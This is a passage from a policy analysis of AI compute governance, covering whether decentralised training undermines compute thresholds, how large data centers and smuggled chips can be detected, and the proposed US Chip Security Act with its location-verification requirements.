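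The range is so wide because neither comparison is very close. Folding@home ran a different kind of calculation that needed far less communication between computers, and Kryś and colleagues warn against converting its speed directly into AI training speed. Bitcoin miners buy equipment because the network pays them in a currency they can sell, and an AI network would need to offer a similar reward. Mining chips also can't train models.

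The estimate also assumes that adding sites reduces efficiency only moderately. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If the loss continues at the same rate, which nobody has tested, a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a conventional one. Epoch AI also expects that developers can combine several ways of compressing the data, but admits that some may not work at scale.

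The recent trend looks slower than 20 times a year. Between the reports on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the computation grew eightfold, or about five times a year, though that rate is based on only two runs. Starting from Covenant-72B, growth of 20 times a year would bring an internet run to 10²⁶ FLOP around the end of 2027, while growth of five times a year would take until the middle of 2029.

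Even the later date requires a huge expansion. Epoch AI puts the speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. That may be a theoretical peak, because the batch sizes and times that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 8.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 20 servers. At the lower speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 37 years. Finishing it in 100 days would require a network 136 times as fast, not counting any efficiency lost by adding sites.

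### Does it defeat compute thresholds?

Dean Ball's 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published shortly after the veto of SB 1047, argued that distributed training might make compute thresholds harder to enforce, because a developer who trains one model at several facilities may look to each provider like a customer too small to check. Ball, a policy writer, already expected thresholds to become less useful as training methods improved.

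Ball also expected the method to improve because almost everyone in AI research would benefit from it. Large companies struggle to find enough electricity in one place, universities could pool clusters of a few hundred chips, and Chinese developers have to work with the chips they can get. But he didn't know whether a training run could span data centers with different owners or different kinds of chip, and he thought training on millions of home computers was unlikely.

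Some of his questions now have answers. INTELLECT-1 was trained on hardware from 30 providers, and Google has used different types of chip in one training run. But nobody has publicly shown such training over the internet at close to the size of the runs that regulatory thresholds target.

Kryś and colleagues share some of Ball's concerns but reach a different conclusion. They separate distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the chips and nobody is in charge. The leading companies already do distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. These sites are large and their owners are well known, so splitting the work among them hides little from a regulator.

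Kryś and colleagues argue that the new methods change how developers can use chips but don't reduce the number they need. Large companies can adopt any useful improvement and will still have far more chips than a community network. They therefore expect export controls to remain relevant. They suggest that the controls focus more on memory and on the links inside a server, which the new methods still depend on.

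This is the stronger argument for a limit as high as 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit applies to a run's total computation, so splitting the run across sites removes some of the evidence but leaves the legal duty in place. Operations wasted through lost efficiency also count towards the limit, which helps the regulator. If a run at many sites needs six times the computation of a conventional one, it will cross the limit with a weaker model.

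Distributed training is more of a concern for rules that depend on someone noticing a large site. In the MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns that developers could use it to avoid registration and monitoring, although a frontier-scale distributed run would be far larger than anything yet tested over the internet. The US rule of November 2026 counts linked data centers together, and MIRI's treaty now limits a site's memory, but both still depend on someone finding out about the sites. Rahman also recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting.

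Decentralised training can also make it unclear who must obey the rule. The EU and California place their duties on a model's provider or developer. Covenant-72B has an identifiable company behind it, Covenant AI, although strangers supplied the chips. Kryś and colleagues describe a future network in which participants coordinate themselves and no one could switch the training off. They say no project had fully achieved this by 2025. If one did, a regulator might have to choose between pursuing every contributor and regulating whoever later offers the model to the public.

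For now, there is little reason to extend the rules to gamers. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 145,000 RTX 5090s for 100 days, with each card performing 8 × 10¹³ operations per second and no loss from slow connections. At the lowest price in October 2026, those cards would cost about $1 billion, roughly ten times the cost of renting H100s for the same run. Anyone with that much money would do better with data-center chips. A lower limit would weaken this argument, since a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only a hundredth as many cards.

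## Finding large sites and tracking chips

A developer who splits a training run across many sites must still report it, but a government also needs a way to find developers who don't report. Large sites are fairly easy to find because they use so much electricity. To find small ones, officials have to track the chips from the factory to the buyer. Recent smuggling cases have each involved thousands of chips.

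### Signs of a large site

A data center needs equipment to bring in power and to remove heat, since almost all the electricity it uses becomes heat. A site that draws 100 megawatts usually has its own substation and a high-voltage line. The grid operator has to plan for such a load, often years ahead, so it knows about the site before anyone installs a chip. An owner who instead generates power on site needs gas turbines, a fuel supply and, in the United States, usually an air-quality permit.

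Most of the cooling equipment stands outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's analysts count the fans in these images, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate how much electricity the hardware inside draws. Images taken over several months also show how construction progresses.

Builders also leave records when they buy land, apply for planning permission, and order transformers, generators and chillers. The chipmaker or server company knows who ordered tens of thousands of chips.

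Looking for heavy power use gives officials a list of addresses to inspect or compare with chip sales. It doesn't prove what a building is for, since aluminium smelters, bitcoin mines and ordinary data centers also use a lot of power.

### The legal limits in megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. Nvidia rates its own server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and electrical losses add another 10 percent, which brings the figure to 1.4 kilowatts, or more at a site with inefficient cooling.

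Newer chips do the same work with less power. The computing hardware at Colossus 2 draws about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, or 2.3 with the same allowance for cooling, and each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The table applies that figure to Nvidia's B300. The last column assumes an average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts.

| Limit | H100s | Power with H100s | Power with B300s | Homes with the same use as the H100s |
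|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | 16 | 22 kW | 12 kW | 19 |
| US rule of November 2026 | 758 | 1.1 MW | 0.5 MW | 880 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 2.4 MW | 1.1 MW | 2,000 |
| Executive Order 14110, at 8 bits | 50,500 | 71 MW | 46 MW | 59,000 |
| The same, at 16 bits | 101,000 | 141 MW | 93 MW | 118,000 |

A government could have enforced the 2023 order without entering the sites, because nobody can connect 50 or 100 megawatts to the grid unnoticed. It could probably also find most 10-megawatt sites, although it would have to distinguish them from factories and ordinary data centers. A one-megawatt site would be harder to identify, because it uses about as much power as a large hospital and a power company has many customers of that size. The November rule depends on who rents the chips, which satellite images can't show.

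The treaty's limit is far too low for this method. The graphics cards in an internet café with 38 RTX 5090s draw 22 kilowatts, as much as two fast home chargers for electric cars. Even an electricity meter on the building wouldn't be enough to tell the café from a cluster of 16 H100s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a 10-megawatt threshold for data centers in its May 2025 guidance to exporters. That is enough power for about 7,100 H100s, whose aggregate total processing performance (TPP) is more than nine times the limit BIS set in November 2026. With B300s, a 10-megawatt site would have almost 20 times the TPP limit. A data center well below the 2025 threshold can therefore still provide restricted customers with many times the computing power that the new rule allows without a license.

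### What smuggling cases show

The best-documented smuggling case is from an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

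The company had agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). The two models have the same TPP, so the order equals 7,032 H100s in processing performance. At half their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could complete 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They would need about 10 megawatts.

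Not all of that hardware reached China. Dallas Express' *Houston Man Pleads Guilty in $160M Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Ring* reports that authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors charged two other businessmen, who ran technology companies in Virginia and New York, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

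Nicholas Ganjei, the federal prosecutor in Texas, told reporters that the smuggled chips were "nothing like the graphics cards you find in a home gaming computer". That is a fair description of 7,000 H100s and H200s with fast links between them, but it exaggerates the difference between single chips, since an RTX 5090 has 42 percent of an H100's TPP.

The largest case is so far only an accusation. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with helping smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters. The company is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) cites the indictment, which a federal court in New York unsealed on 19 March.

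A week later the Justice Department announced a third case, against two Americans and a Chinese national. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a plot to send China 600 chips worth $170 million. That would be $283,000 per chip, about ten times the normal price, so the 600 were probably servers with eight chips each.

| Defendants | Value | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
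| Hsu and Hao Global | $160 million | 7,032 | guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Super Micro co-founder and two others | $2.5 billion | about 80,000 | charges, March 2026 |
| Two Americans and a Chinese national | $170 million | about 4,800 | charges, March 2026 |

The estimate for the second case uses Scher and colleagues' price of about $31,000 per H100. If the servers contained newer, more expensive chips, there were fewer chips, but each was faster.

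Together the three cases involve about 92,000 chips, or 6 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. If the accusations are true, that is a rough minimum for attempted smuggling, and nobody knows how much more went undetected. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Barnett points out that smuggled chips often have no formal records, so investigators can't trace them through supply chains and payments in the usual way.

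Chinese companies reportedly bought a million gaming and workstation cards within a year. Together, those cards had roughly three to five times the TPP of the chips in these cases. Some of the cards were lawful to export, so better enforcement against smugglers would not have stopped them.

Investigations can also take a long time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, it put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which means American exporters need a license to supply the company.

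### Registers, inspections and rewards

Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all of them. A register could start at those factories, with the chipmaker recording each chip's serial number, buyer and destination. Later owners would report resales, moves and broken chips. The proposed MIRI treaty would require something similar for every cluster above 16 H100s.

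A register can also help officials spot purchases that make no sense. Hao Global had been dormant since 2014 when it agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips. An official who saw that entry could have asked where the company had the 10 megawatts of power needed to run them.

Barnett also warns that a government that expects a treaty may stockpile chips before it starts, and that few armies would let a rival's inspectors count the chips in their data centers. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large sites, which makes it easier to find, but the number of missing chips matters more than the percentage. If officials could account for 99.5 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the rest would equal about 7,400 H100s.

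Inspectors can test a register by checking a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If 5 percent of the chips on a site's list are missing, an inspector who asks to see the chips for 60 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector also has to confirm that the hardware is genuine, for example by running a calculation on it. The Washington Examiner reports that the defendants in one smuggling case allegedly placed dummy servers in a warehouse.

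Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions only "periodic" inspections, which would give an owner time to prepare. Inspections, Rehman argues, should be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound.

Informants can reveal violations that registers and satellites do not detect. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines BIS collects because of their information. BIS would have 120 days to open a secure website for reports and 60 days to start investigating a credible report. The bill would also forbid employers from punishing staff who lawfully report violations. The House must approve the bill before it can go to the president.

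This kind of reward should work best against companies with money and property in the United States. If a fine brought in $100 million, the informant would receive $10 million to $30 million, enough to tempt a technician or an accountant. But if the offender is a shell company abroad, BIS may collect nothing, and the informant would then get nothing.

### How response time limits distance

Inspectors visit occasionally, whereas a chip could confirm its location every day. The usual proposal has three steps:

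1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because they must make a round trip, each millisecond of response time allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds over fibre is therefore no more than 1,000 kilometres from it. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, so a cautious calculation would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond of response time, which puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres.

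China's Hainan island is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore in less than 13 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan, however good the connection. The test is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, a round trip of about one millisecond, and ordinary network equipment can add more delay than that. To confirm that a chip is in Hanoi and not across the border, the server would have to be very close to the data center.

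A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has been smuggled, because a busy network can also cause one. Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. With several servers in different countries, an honest owner's chip is more likely to return at least one fast reply. If none arrives for days, someone has to visit the site.

The method also depends on the secret key staying in the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else. Former engineer Tim Fist expects country-level precision, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. That is enough for export controls, but it wouldn't help a treaty inspector who needs to know which building a chip is in.

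### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act doesn't insist on this method. Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June would require a "chip security mechanism" for data-center chips sent abroad. Several would qualify:

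- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements from a US company, or another that the Commerce Department trusts, that it still controls all the chips
- location checks based on response time
- any other mechanism that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The Commerce Department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company might only have to sign a statement for its data center in Malaysia, while a new local company might have to install tracking software. This would reduce the cost for established firms, but it would rely on their honesty, and the Super Micro charges involve people associated with a well-known American manufacturer.

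The department would have one year from enactment to introduce the requirement. It could later demand stronger mechanisms, but these might take up to four years. Rehman notes that the original bill set the first deadline at 180 days. The bill has also become weaker since the committee's March version, which required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be. In the June text, the rule "may" include this duty.

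The act also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a register of every covered chip's location and current user, and to make companies supply the information. Rehman argues that the register should be mandatory because it would help to enforce the act now and a treaty later.

### Which chips, and what about gamers?

The original bill, published by the House Select Committee on China, defined covered chips by their export control classification numbers, starting with 3A090, which includes the RTX 5090. Huizenga's June text excludes any chip or product that is not "designed or marketed" for data centers, so gaming cards would not have to report their location. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the draft bill as excluding consumer hardware.

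The exclusion protects gamers, but it relies on the same label that exempts the RTX Pro 5500 from the chip limits. Nobody would track the RTX 5090s that workshops in China refit for servers either, although export controls cover that card. Tracking the Pro 5500 would be pointless under current law, because Nvidia may sell it directly to Chinese companies.

Chips inside the United States would be exempt as well. A university in Ohio that bought 256 H100s would have no new duties, while a university in Brazil might have to accept audits or tracking software for the same purchase.

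### Is location verification feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and physicist who has designed chips, disagrees. He said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

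In November 2026 Foster added that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. He quoted their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

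Other evidence supports Foster. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions demonstrations of the response-time method on H100s. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, which can track locations for US government audits.

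That announcement makes it hard to argue that location tracking is technically infeasible. The industry has a better case that the technology is untested, because Alphabet controls its own data centers and has no reason to deceive itself, whereas a smuggler would try to defeat the check. Trade associations want validation "at a global deployment scale" first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can test the technology at that scale without deploying it. BIS could avoid the problem by introducing the technology in stages, starting with exports to a few countries where smuggling is common and comparing the software's results with surprise inspections.

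### The privacy objection

A response-time check reveals a chip's identity and approximate location, but not the data or model it is working on. For a data center, that is a modest loss of privacy, since the seller usually knows the address already. A central record of every chip's user is more sensitive, because it would show the American government, and anyone who hacked it, how much computing power each foreign company had and when it added more.

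In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argued that the original proposal was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good. Foreign buyers may also distrust hardware that reports to a server under American law, whatever data it sends. Huizenga's text includes provisions meant to limit these risks. Commerce would have to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when developing stronger mechanisms, and consider how its rules could work in countries with strict data laws. It could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily.

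The text also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The department could still require one if other laws give it that power. Foster plans a stricter bill for next year, which would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before the chip could connect.

Tracking would be much more intrusive in a home. A serial number, a purchase record and an internet address together could link a gaming card to a household and show when its owner was online. The exclusion in the June text avoids this, but a later bill based on performance alone could bring the problem back.

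### The defense bill and the staff to enforce it

Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December 2026, but leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. They had also agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported, citing unnamed people, that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December and that the three bills had changed little. Negotiators still had to publish the final package, and both chambers had to vote on it. The House had passed its own version in July, but the Senate had been unable to begin debate on one, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The package will probably pass, since Congress has passed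 a defense bill every year for half a century. If the president signs it in December, the first tracking or audit requirements would be due by December 2027.

Even then, BIS would need people to enforce them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would add work for 10 full-time employees and cost $12 million by 2031. That is less than a tenth of the value of the chips in the Hsu case. The employees would write the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The office expects the act to lead to penalties for very few additional people.

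The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) has also approved a bill to station more BIS export control officers abroad. Without the additional officers, exporters and their customers would probably have to arrange most of the audits themselves.
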